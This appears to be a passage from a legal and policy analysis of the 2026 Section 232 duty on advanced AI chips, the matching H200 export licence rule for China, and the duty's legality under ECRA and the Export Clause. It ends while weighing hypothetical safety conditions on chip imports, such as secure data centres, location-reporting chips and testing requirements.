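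An importer claims an exemption by entering the exemption's heading number on the customs declaration. Anyone importing goods under the three codes has to make a declaration, even for an ordinary office server. Products outside the windows, like that server, go under a separate heading. White & Case found that the instructions did not specify what proof an importer must supply. Customs requires records of actual use under some older provisions, such as the one for farm machinery, and the proclamation lets Commerce require end-use certifications for chips.

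The proclamation has no system for checking how exempt chips are used after import. Unlike the relief for drug companies, the chip exemptions have no reporting or audit requirements and no repayment clause. The only evidence of use is the importer's declaration, backed by the ordinary penalties for lying to Customs. Officials trying to learn where frontier compute goes would therefore get little from the exemptions except the tariff heading the importer declared.

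### What one H200 owes

Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200, so this example assumes $30,000. A company that imports one for a 150-megawatt AI data centre in Virginia declares heading 9903.79.03 and pays no Section 232 duty. If Nvidia imports one to test it and then send it to a customer in Shanghai, none of the exemptions applies, so Nvidia declares heading 9903.79.01 and pays a 25% duty, or $7,500.

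The duty on a China-bound chip could be less than 25% of its final price, because customs calculates it on the chip's value when it enters the United States, which may be less than the Chinese customer eventually pays. If Nvidia could justify an import value of $20,000, for example, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the final price.

Two provisions stop exporters from recovering or avoiding the duty. The United States normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer later re-exports, a practice called drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for these chips. Without that clause, most of the duty on H200s bound for China would have been refundable. Importers can also normally avoid duty by holding goods in a foreign trade zone, which the law treats as outside the customs territory for duty purposes, and shipping them abroad from there. The licence rule appears to close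 that route by requiring testing inside the customs territory.

The 25% rate seems to have come from bargaining with Nvidia. Taylor (2026), in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers under oath that Trump had first asked for 50% and that Huang had countered with 15%. Trump announced the 25% rate on 8 December 2025, two weeks before he received the Commerce report that recommended it.

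### The matching licence rule

Until January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", refusing them unless there was a strong reason not to. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, or to a Chinese company's data centre in another country, still face a presumption of denial.

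TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so an exporter must first import the chip into the United States to get the easier review, and the import triggers the duty. The proclamation does not mention China, and the rule does not mention the tariff, but each would accomplish much less without the other. Whether the government may charge for exports in this way is a separate constitutional question.

The export rule's limits cover a wider range of chips than the tariff's windows. An H100 or MI300X qualifies for case-by-case review but falls outside the tariff, so on paper an exporter could send one through the United States to China without paying the duty.

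To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify several things:

- **Supply.** Exports will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
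- **Users.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and nobody barred on those grounds will have remote access to them.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers. The exporter must describe these and the site's physical security, and must list any intended remote users from eight places, among them China, Russia and Iran.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will check every shipment there before export.

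If American customers had bought one million H200s, Nvidia could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The introduction to the rule states the cap in chips and the binding text states it in total processing performance (TPP), but the two are equivalent for a single model. The cap rises with American sales of the same model, so it will hardly rise once American buyers move on to newer chips.

The rule requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed, to make sure it is no faster than the licence allows. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, and it does not have to look for tampering or check that the chip can report its location. The official announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described the tests more broadly,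 as verifying "performance and security".

The most demanding condition applies to buyers that rent out the chips as cloud computing. The exporter must verify that these buyers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not named on the licence, unless BIS approves. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese cloud provider's customer from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications, but it would have trouble detecting a breach inside a Chinese data centre.

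### What Nvidia sold and what China let in

Sales started slowly. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter and assumed none of it would come from sales of data-centre computing products to China.

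China kept most of the chips out. It licenses H200 imports case by case, so each sale needs approval from both the American and Chinese governments. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the first chips had arrived under this system. The American licences reportedly allowed each approved company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. By August, Chinese-made chips had taken much of the market.

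Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, more than it had forecast, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

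These figures are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion in sales would be about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with the deliveries. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at that price, and the duty would have been up to $4.5 billion if all of it had come through the United States. Nvidia may not have booked those chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate of the stock may be too high.

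The government has not published how much the duty has raised. Taylor, a former Homeland Security official and a critic of the President, puts the total at up to about $1 billion and complains that nobody has accounted for the money. A 25 percent duty on $2.4 billion in sales would raise $600 million, so his figure is possible if sales in other quarters were large or if the duty also covered chips still in storage. The proclamation does not set the revenue aside for any purpose.

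The arrangement let Beijing block American revenue from the duty, because the US government collects it only when a Chinese buyer can take delivery or a supplier is willing to import chips in advance. It also did little to reduce the American dependence on foreign factories that justified the duty. Chips that spend a few days in an American laboratory do not add to American data centres' reliance on Taiwan, so taxing them does not reduce it.

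### The second phase

The proclamation required officials to report on the trade talks by 14 April. It also required Commerce to review the market and inform the President by 1 July, to help him decide whether to modify the duty. The review was still unpublished in late August, but Commerce may have met the deadline, because the proclamation does not require publication. The 180 days that the proclamation allowed for reaching agreements with other countries ended on 13 July.

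In late August Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration was considering sweeping new chip tariffs (The News International, *Trump administration weighs new sweeping tariffs on semiconductors*, 2026). The plan could extend to servers, laptops and games consoles, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production (Free Press Journal, *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*). Technology groups warned that the tariffs would slow data centre construction.

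Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the outline on 2 September. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that he called the coming policy "targeted" and "thoughtful" and compared it to the treatment of medicines. Companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, and the rest should expect a tariff. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described the same plan as a broad tariff with exemptions. The plan could be both targeted and broad, since a duty can cover many products and still exempt the biggest suppliers.

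South Korea, home to the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, responded the next day that no details had been settled (The Korea Times, *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks*, 2026). Chinese analysts told the Global Times that tariffs alone were unlikely to reshape such a global industry and would raise costs along the supply chain (Ma, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, 2026). The analysts have an interest in that conclusion, although American technology companies make the same point about costs.

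Lutnick's plan would make duty-free entry for frontier compute depend on where the manufacturer builds its factories, rather than on how the importer uses the chip, as the January exemptions do. A data-centre operator could then lower its duty bill only by choosing a different supplier, and Customs would have less reason to ask how anyone uses the chips. By early December the President had not issued a second proclamation, so the January duty and its exemptions still applied.

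## Whether the government may charge for chip sales to China

The 25% duty on China-bound chips began as a demand for a share of sales. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a slower chip designed for that market, and AMD from selling its MI308 there. It reversed the decision in July. On 6 August President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. The Commerce Department approved the licences two days later. AMD accepted the same rate, and Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20%.

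One Wall Street firm expected the deals to raise about $2 billion, but Nvidia paid nothing. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified on 2 December 2026 that he had told the administration Nvidia would not pay because there was "no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). He also cited the Constitution and ECRA, the export control law, which he read as forbidding the charge. Nvidia had shipped only a small number of H20s.

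Supporters of the 15% deals could call them voluntary agreements, separate from the licences. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was murky even on that view (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). The Tax Policy Center doubted that a payment is voluntary if a company cannot get a licence without it.

Trump met Huang again on 3 December 2025 to discuss the H200, a much faster chip. By Teter's account in AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), Trump considered rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, and Huang told him that 25% would make sales unviable. Five days later, Trump announced a 25% rate and said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. This time the administration gave the charge a legal form, an import duty under Section 232 that Customs would collect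 when the chips came to the United States for a security review.

### Imports that the government requires

Section 232 lets the President only "adjust the imports" of an article, and critics argue that the chip duty does not do this. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), called the President's authority "debatable". Vivian Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, had argued in January that he has none. Dong is a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group concerned with the safety of new technology.

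Both analyses rely on the exemptions. The proclamation cites US dependence on foreign factories to meet domestic demand for chips as a problem, but exempts nearly every chip imported to meet that demand. The chips subject to the duty enter mainly because the licence rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a court could see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the statute allows the government to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

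It also gave two replies. First, some domestic buyers may still have to pay the duty despite the exemptions, such as a cloud company that is too large to count as a startup but whose site is too small to count as a data centre. Second, a manufacturer could avoid the duty by making the chips in the United States, so the duty might encourage domestic production. The second reply is mostly theoretical until American plants can package accelerators.

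The government could also cite Commerce's finding that AI chips threaten national security when they do not contribute to the American technology supply chain. A chip that enters the country for a short stay in a laboratory and then goes to China fits that description. But Commerce's own rule requires the chip to enter, so a judge might ask how importing it can threaten national security.

Under current case law, the government would probably still win this argument. The duty falls directly on an imported article, unlike President Carter's petrol fee, and courts do not examine a president's motives for a tariff. Trump's remark that he wanted Nvidia "to pay us as a country something" would therefore matter little. An importer's best chance would be a court that followed *Loper Bright* and looked for the best reading of "adjust".

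Dong also argues that both charges are taxes, which only Congress can authorise. She relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), in which the Supreme Court distinguished a fee for a specific service from a levy that raises general revenue. Three weeks after her article, in its ruling on emergency tariffs, the Court confirmed that Section 232 authorises duties, which weakens her case against the 25% charge. But it also insisted that the President needs a statute to raise revenue, and the administration never named one for the 15% charge.

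### The bar on licence fees

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export licence application at any stage, from filing to decision. This could mean only that BIS may not charge applicants for its work, or it could have a broader meaning that stops the government from making companies pay for a licence by any route, including a duty under another statute. The Congressional Research Service found the broader reading arguable but could not find any court decision on the provision.

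The case for the broad reading is that the duty and the licence rule are closely linked. The government issued them within a day of each other, for the same chips, to carry out a deal that Trump had described as permission in return for a percentage. Dong argues that the administration only changed where it collects the money, from the licensing office to the customs entry.

However, the duty and the licence requirement do not match perfectly, so the government can argue that the duty is a tax on certain imports, which many licence applicants happen to pay. An exporter owes the duty when the chip enters the United States, even if BIS later refuses the licence. An H100 can qualify for the easier licence review without incurring any duty. Chips made in the United States would need a licence but incur no duty.

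A judge who gave "in connection with" its ordinary meaning could easily reject that defence, because a charge can be connected with an application even if the two don't match in every case. A challenger would have more trouble finding a court that can enforce the fee bar. ECRA exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review, although Dong argues that courts can still stop an agency that breaks a clear and specific prohibition. BIS would answer that it charges nothing, because Customs collects the duty under the President's proclamation. A suit against the duty would probably belong in the Court of International Trade, where the importer would have to argue that an export statute limits a tariff power.

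### The ban on export taxes

The Export Clause of the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates to the 1787 convention, whose states depended on crop exports, insisted on it. The Supreme Court has applied the clause beyond taxes on the goods themselves. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) it struck down a stamp tax on export bills of lading, which are shipping documents. In *Thames & Mersey* (1915) it barred a tax on insurance policies for export voyages, and in *United States v. IBM* (1996) it declined the government's request to abandon that rule.

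The Export Clause forbids taxes on goods "in course of exportation" or "because of their intended exportation", but it does not exempt exporters from general taxes. In *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), the Supreme Court let the government collect income tax from a company that mainly exported, because the tax applied to all corporate income.

The government's case is that the chip duty applies before any export begins. An H200 that arrives in California is an import, its owner could still sell it to an American buyer, and BIS might refuse the licence to send it abroad. An ordinary duty on foreign steel does not become an export tax just because the importer later ships the steel to Canada.

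But the duty on the steel applies wherever it goes next, whereas the duty on the H200 usually depends on the chip's destination. An exporter also could not realistically avoid the duty by shipping the chip directly from Taiwan to China, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse direct shipments, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. The proclamation also denies exporters the usual refund when the goods leave.

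The government can still charge exporters a user fee, which pays for a service they receive. The leading case is *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998), about a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value. The Court unanimously held that the charge was a tax when applied to exports, because a cargo's value is not a reliable measure of how much its owner uses the harbour. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States* (2022), a federal appeals court took the same approach to a per-barrel charge on exported crude oil. Dong explains that the court asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the goods and how closely it matched the services the government provided.

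The chip duty would be hard to defend on both points. It is a percentage of the chips' value. An independent laboratory does the testing, so the government's main service is the licence review. If the administration justified the duty as payment for that review, it would be admitting that it charges a fee ECRA forbids. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration does not appear to have claimed the duty is a user fee.

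The H20 deal was easier to defend under the Export Clause because those chips went from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. Dong accepts that some cases confine the clause to goods shipped from American soil, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question. Routing the H200 through the United States let the administration use a statute that allows duties, but it also made the Export Clause harder to avoid.

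The Congressional Research Service considered the outcome uncertain, while Dong thought the H200 duty violates the Export Clause. Her argument seems stronger, because the Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice and this one falls almost entirely on exports. The clause also binds Congress, so lawmakers could amend Section 232 or repeal the ECRA fee bar, but they could not authorise a tax on exports.

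### Who could sue

To challenge a policy in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the policy caused and that a ruling would remedy. Nvidia and AMD would have standing as soon as they paid the duty, since a refund would make them whole. But they could lose the licences if they won. The Congressional Research Service warned that the government might refuse to approve the sales if it could not collect the money. Peter Harrell had made a similar point about the 15% deals in August 2025, when he told Connecticut Public (2025) that the two companies had just agreed to them and were unlikely plaintiffs.

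Alibaba or ByteDance might also have standing to challenge the charge if Nvidia passed on the cost, because in *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997) the Supreme Court let a customer challenge a tax on its supplier. But Dong thinks they would rather pay extra than risk losing the chips by suing. Teter testified that he sent draft licence conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent at the request of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and passed their comments to American officials.

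Dong looks further afield for plaintiffs:

- **Chinese chipmakers**, such as Huawei and Cambricon, which lose sales to Nvidia.
- **American cloud and AI companies**, which compete with the Chinese firms that receive the chips, or with Nvidia for Chinese customers.
- **Other buyers of chips**, who may wait longer or pay more because Nvidia is also supplying China. Companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, which share TSMC's factories, could make a related claim.
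- **Trade associations** that have at least one member with standing.

All of these plaintiffs would be objecting to the licences, not the duty, and a ruling against the duty alone would leave the licence rule in force. Nvidia could then sell the same chips to China without paying the 25%, which would leave its competitors worse off. The plaintiffs would have to show a judge that the government would stop issuing licences once the payments stopped. Trump's public statements support that, but predicting what an administration will do is an awkward basis for a lawsuit. American buyers have a further difficulty because the licence rule already requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

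States are the more promising candidates, because their injury comes from the charge itself. Dong notes that most states tax a share of a company's profits in this way:

state tax = state rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ total sales)

If Nvidia bore $600 million in duty, its net income would fall by that amount. A state with a 9% corporate income tax rate and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $600 million × 0.09 × 0.1, or $5.4 million. The Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenue as an injury, and states have already sued over the Section 122 surcharge and the forced-labour duties. To sue over the chip duty, a state would first need to know how much Nvidia had paid and how much it had passed on. The government has not published the total paid.

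The sales also started late. Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on 22 April 2026 that China had not yet let any H200s in, according to the Office of Sen. Coons (2026). Until chips shipped, few companies could point to any harm.

Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, claiming that ECRA forbids the government to require payments in connection with an export licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, they asked only to see company records. Delaware law allows this if shareholders have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. A judge could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether the arrangement is legal, and no court appears to have ruled on that question by early December 2026.

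### What Congress has asked

Members of both parties immediately objected to the 15% deals. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned against giving the government an incentive to license sales that would improve China's AI (Fortune, 2025). In a September 2025 letter, 15 House Democrats cited the ECRA fee bar and the *IBM* case and asked the President to reverse the arrangement (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025), but he did not. That December, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks sent Kessler a letter about the H200 decision (California Insider, *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*).

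The inquiries became much more serious in November 2026, after press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang. On 11 November, lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House, asking them to preserve their records on chip exports to China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The next day Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, opened an investigation into the charge. In their letter, they described the duty as an apparent attempt "to mask an unconstitutional export tax" and told Commerce to keep its records on the Section 232 investigation, including the unpublished report to the President (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

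Wyden and Neal also pointed to at least $26 million that Huang and Nvidia had directed towards Trump's personal priorities, such as the White House ballroom. Meeks said Huang had testified that the administration solicited the ballroom donation, and that Nvidia gave it shortly before the H200 decision (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). That timing does not prove a bargain, but the Tax Policy Center warned in 2025 that companies will use political influence to escape an export charge if officials can choose which companies pay it.

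Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard Teter's testimony on 2 December and described it on television that evening. *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Meeks said Teter had objected to the H20 payment and that Trump then "designed a way to get around the Constitution" for the H200. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) gives a similar account.

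The transcript, which the committees released on 7 December, supports what Meeks said about the H20, but it is his own conclusion that the H200 duty is a way around the Constitution. Teter's main objection was that no law required Nvidia to pay, and the January proclamation created a legal requirement. His other objection, that the Constitution forbids export fees, could also apply to the H200, but the published accounts do not quote him saying so.

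Republican leaders have concentrated on security. When they released the transcript, Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked for further investigation and stronger export controls (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). Their joint statement did not mention the 25%. Teter had given them cause for concern by saying that he knew of no checks inside China on where the H200s had gone. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) adds that Teter could not recall whether the licences required any.

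Meeks expects more hearings in January 2027. Wyden and Warren, the incoming chairs of the Senate Finance and Banking committees, will by then have more power to demand documents. In a 2 December letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they asked Nvidia about its tax and accounting practices for sales through Singapore. Congress could also pass H.R. 6875, a House bill that would block most licences to export advanced chips to China unless Congress approved each one.

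### How a doubtful charge can last

Courts struck down the emergency tariffs within a year because thousands of importers paid them and got nothing in return, so some were bound to sue. Very few companies pay the chip duty, and they get access to the Chinese market in exchange. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it is lawful. The Congressional Research Service concluded that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the executive branch can run such arrangements.

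That protection depends on the bargain staying attractive to Nvidia, which stopped shipping these chips to China in the autumn of 2026. If sales do not resume, Nvidia has less to lose by suing and could value a refund of the duty more than the administration's goodwill. An importer normally has two years to bring a tariff claim in the trade court.

The same reasoning applies to safety conditions on chips. A company may accept a legally doubtful condition in exchange for something it could not otherwise get, such as a licence to sell to China. American data centres already import their accelerators without paying the duty, so a new condition on those imports would only add to their owners' costs, and the owners would have strong reason to challenge it.

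## Whether safety conditions can be attached to chip imports

No president has yet used Section 232 to put a safety condition on AI chips. The exemptions from the January 2026 duty depend on what the importer will do with the chips, and an operator can claim the data-centre exemption even if the building is poorly secured. The August 2026 drone tariff comes closest to a precedent because it gives temporary relief to drones already cleared on security grounds.

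No prominent legal scholar or policy group appears to have proposed a safety condition on chip imports either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews eleven groups of laws that might let the government track or license frontier AI. It deliberately includes unlikely ones, and covers the Atomic Energy Act but not Section 232. Groups that want conditions on chips mostly want them attached to exports. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent wrote in a client alert, *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, that even linking the January duty to export licences would be a "novel use" of the statute.

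The four designs below are therefore hypothetical, although the second borrows from proposals about exports:

- a duty exemption only for data centres that meet a security standard;
- an import licence for chips above a TPP threshold, which Commerce grants only if the chips can report their location;
- a bar on imports by AI developers that refuse outside testing of their models;
- a duty to report large training runs after the owner has installed the chips.

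Each safety condition raises the same questions. The first is whether the threat comes from the imports themselves, and the second is whether the condition adjusts imports or regulates conduct inside the United States. It also matters whether Customs could check compliance after entry and punish a breach, and whether a court would want clearer statutory language from Congress.

### Reading Section 232 broadly

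Under Section 232, the President is to adjust imports "so that such imports will not threaten" national security. On a broad reading, a measure can meet this standard by making imported chips safe, without reducing their number. A rule that chips must have a certain feature, or go only to secure buildings, could do that. The phrase "under such circumstances" also supports this reading, because it allows officials to find a threat in how goods arrive or who receives them. The Supreme Court relied on that phrase in *Algonquin* when it refused to limit presidents to quotas.

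The factors in subsection (d) include how the "use" of imported goods affects the country's capacity to meet its security needs. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that American cyber defenders rely on, officials could find that importing thousands of accelerators into poorly guarded buildings had contributed to the loss. Under *USP Holdings*, judges would not weigh the evidence for that finding.

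Past practice offers some support for attaching safety conditions to chip imports. Commerce has already defined the threat from AI chips partly by what importers do with them, and the threat from drones partly by their software. Officials decided firm by firm who could hold an oil import licence, and drug companies now accept audits in return for a lower duty.

A president who can ban an import, as Carter did with Iranian oil, might also seem able to allow it in under conditions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in its 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs, but it did so because tariffs raise revenue, which a security standard does not.

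### Reading it narrowly

The statute gives the President power over imports, and a chip stops being an import soon after it clears customs. *Algonquin* and *Duncan* both count against measures whose effect on imports is remote.

The argument that a power to ban includes a power to set terms would also justify too much. American companies buy foreign computers, vehicles and machine tools, so a president who could attach any term to any import could write privacy or labour rules for much of the economy. Judges would look for a limit, and the natural one is that the term must deal with a danger the imports create.

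Congress also made imports depend on conduct in the neighbouring section, which covers people who violate export controls. A challenger could argue that Congress would not have needed that section if Section 232 already let the President shut out importers because of their conduct.

More justices could apply the major questions doctrine to a safety condition on chip imports than the three who applied it in the emergency tariff case. The three dissenters in that case treated tariffs as foreign affairs, but a rule about testing models in California is hard to describe that way, and all three joined the rulings against the vaccine mandate and student-loan relief. Up to six justices might therefore demand clear authorisation for a condition that governed domestic AI development.

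Challengers could also cite a 2024 Senate bill whose findings include testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond adequately to the risks of frontier models. Courts give little weight to a later Congress's view of an older law, and even less to a bill that did not pass. Still, the finding is in tension with a claim that a 1962 trade law already provided that authority.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail the more a condition regulates the owner's behaviour rather than the chip itself. The four designs differ in how far they do this.

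### A duty exemption for secure data centres

The first design would keep the data-centre exemption but limit it to sites that meet a security standard, covering, for example, who may enter the building and how the operator stores model weights. This would be easy to draft, since the President could add a security test alongside the 100-megawatt floor. Commerce probably could not do this alone, because the proclamation in the Federal Register lets the Secretary add exempt uses but not narrow an exemption that the President has granted.

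The President would also have to widen the duty, which does not cover Blackwell chips. The broader chip tariff that Lutnick outlined in September 2026 would be a natural place to do this. Companies that commit to security could then receive the same relief he promised to companies that manufacture in the United States.

The incentive to comply could be large. CCIA estimated in October that a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on data-centre construction, or about $1.6 billion on a $10 billion project. An operator that could meet the standard for less than that would have good reason to do so. The association wants the opposite change, an exemption for every American data centre regardless of size.

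The weakest part of the legal case is that the threat does not depend on whether the chips are imported. A thief can copy model weights as easily from a data centre that uses Arizona-made chips as from one that uses Taiwanese chips. The government's best answer is to rely on Commerce's finding about chips that do not contribute to the American technology supply chain. It could argue that a data centre that foreign spies can break into builds up a rival's AI as well as America's. That argument is a stretch, but courts have accepted weakly supported findings before.

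The design is much stronger on the question of adjusting imports. The only legal obligation is a duty on an imported article at the border, and the operator can ignore the security standard and pay the duty. A court would probably treat this as an ordinary tariff with a demanding exemption and would not require clearer authorization from Congress. An operator that lost the exemption could sue, but a judge who found the security standard unlawful might strike down the whole exemption and leave the 25% duty in place.

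The option to pay also means that a developer in a hurry could run an insecure data centre lawfully.

### An import licence for chips that report their location

The second design depends on functions inside the chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls these hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning secure components in a chip or the equipment around it that help enforce a rule. They are common in consumer products. iPhones, for instance, use them to keep out unauthorised apps.

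Location verification is the simplest of them for AI chips. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = ½ × speed of light × round-trip time

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore signals a chip and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther from the server by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is.

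Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the location check places a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles and does not reveal what it is computing. An owner could cheat by taking the chip offline, which is easy but alerts officials, or by faking the reply, which he thinks would be very difficult at scale. CNAS is more cautious about hardware security in general, since commercial mechanisms don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It wants public and private investment to harden them.

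Two other mechanisms would limit what a chip can do. Bandwidth bottlenecking caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer cannot join thousands of them into a training cluster. Offline licensing gives a chip a digital permit that it uses up as it computes, and the chip slows down or stops when the permit runs out. Burga expects these mechanisms to need years of research, but he thinks location checks could begin quickly because advanced chips already have the necessary functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a bill to require location verification, also cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips and reports that Nvidia agrees it can build the feature in software.

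Burga's proposal concerns exports. Under rules that the Trump administration later abandoned, companies in many countries could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, without an export licence. He would have cut that to 3.2 million, or 200 H100s, in countries where he suspected smuggling, and kept the higher limit only for chips with a security certificate. His draft requires that tampering be costly or easy to detect, that exporters report any sign of it, and that BIS be able to withdraw the certificate. An import licence could use almost the same wording.

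An import licence that required only that the chip can report its location would clearly adjust imports. Import licences are a traditional trade restriction, as the oil programme showed, and the condition would concern the article itself. A customs officer could check the model number against a list of approved chips. Opponents would have trouble calling this a regulation of domestic conduct. A rule that the owner must keep the feature switched on for five years would be easier to describe that way.

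The threat is harder to establish. A chip imported for a data centre in Virginia becomes a danger when someone smuggles it out, which is an export problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, but a Section 232 finding would need evidence about those that passed through the United States. An American import rule would not have applied to a sale that CNAS describes, in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them on to China.

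An import licence requiring location reporting might still have spread the feature around the world indirectly, because Nvidia would have had little reason to make one version of a chip for the United States, its biggest market, and another without the feature for Malaysia. This is probably the best policy argument for the condition. It is less useful as a legal argument, because it amounts to using import law to improve the enforcement of export law.

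Judges might still accept the finding because their review is limited, and a licence for a product feature does not look like a power so sweeping that it needs clearer authorization from Congress. The answer could change if officials used the same licence to require bandwidth limits on chips for American buyers, because the government would then be deciding how large a model an American company may train.

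### A bar on developers that refuse testing

The third design would stop an AI developer from importing chips unless it let outside experts test its models for dangerous abilities. The threat in this case comes from the model, and it would be the same if the developer had trained the model on American-made chips or on rented machines in Norway. The government could reply that the imported chips are used to make the model, but that argument would apply to nearly every import, since nearly all are used to make something.

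A rule that bars a developer from importing chips unless it admits safety testers is an embargo in form, and presidents have used Section 232 for embargoes. But a refinery could comply with the bans on Iranian and Libyan oil by buying elsewhere, while a developer could not comply with this rule by changing its supplier. It would have to open its laboratory to testers, and could then import the same chips it had already planned to import. This makes it difficult to argue that the rule's purpose is to adjust imports.

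The importer is often a server manufacturer or a cloud company, and many developers rent their computing power, so a bar that applied only to a developer's own imports would miss most developers. To reach them, officials would have to prohibit cloud companies from renting imported chips to a developer that refused testing, which would be a rule about contracts between American companies.

President Trump's policy would count against making testing a condition of chip imports if the condition were challenged in court. His executive order of 2 June 2026 set up government reviews of up to 30 days for new frontier models before release, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The law firm doubts that the reviews are voluntary, because ten days later the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to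 two Anthropic models. But those controls rested on export law. To attach a testing condition to chip imports, the government would have to explain why a trade statute supports a requirement that the President had chosen not to impose directly.

A court would be more likely to require clear authorization from Congress for this design than for the others. Some supporters of mandatory review seem to agree, since an article in War on the Rocks argues for creating a review agency by statute.

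### A duty to report training runs

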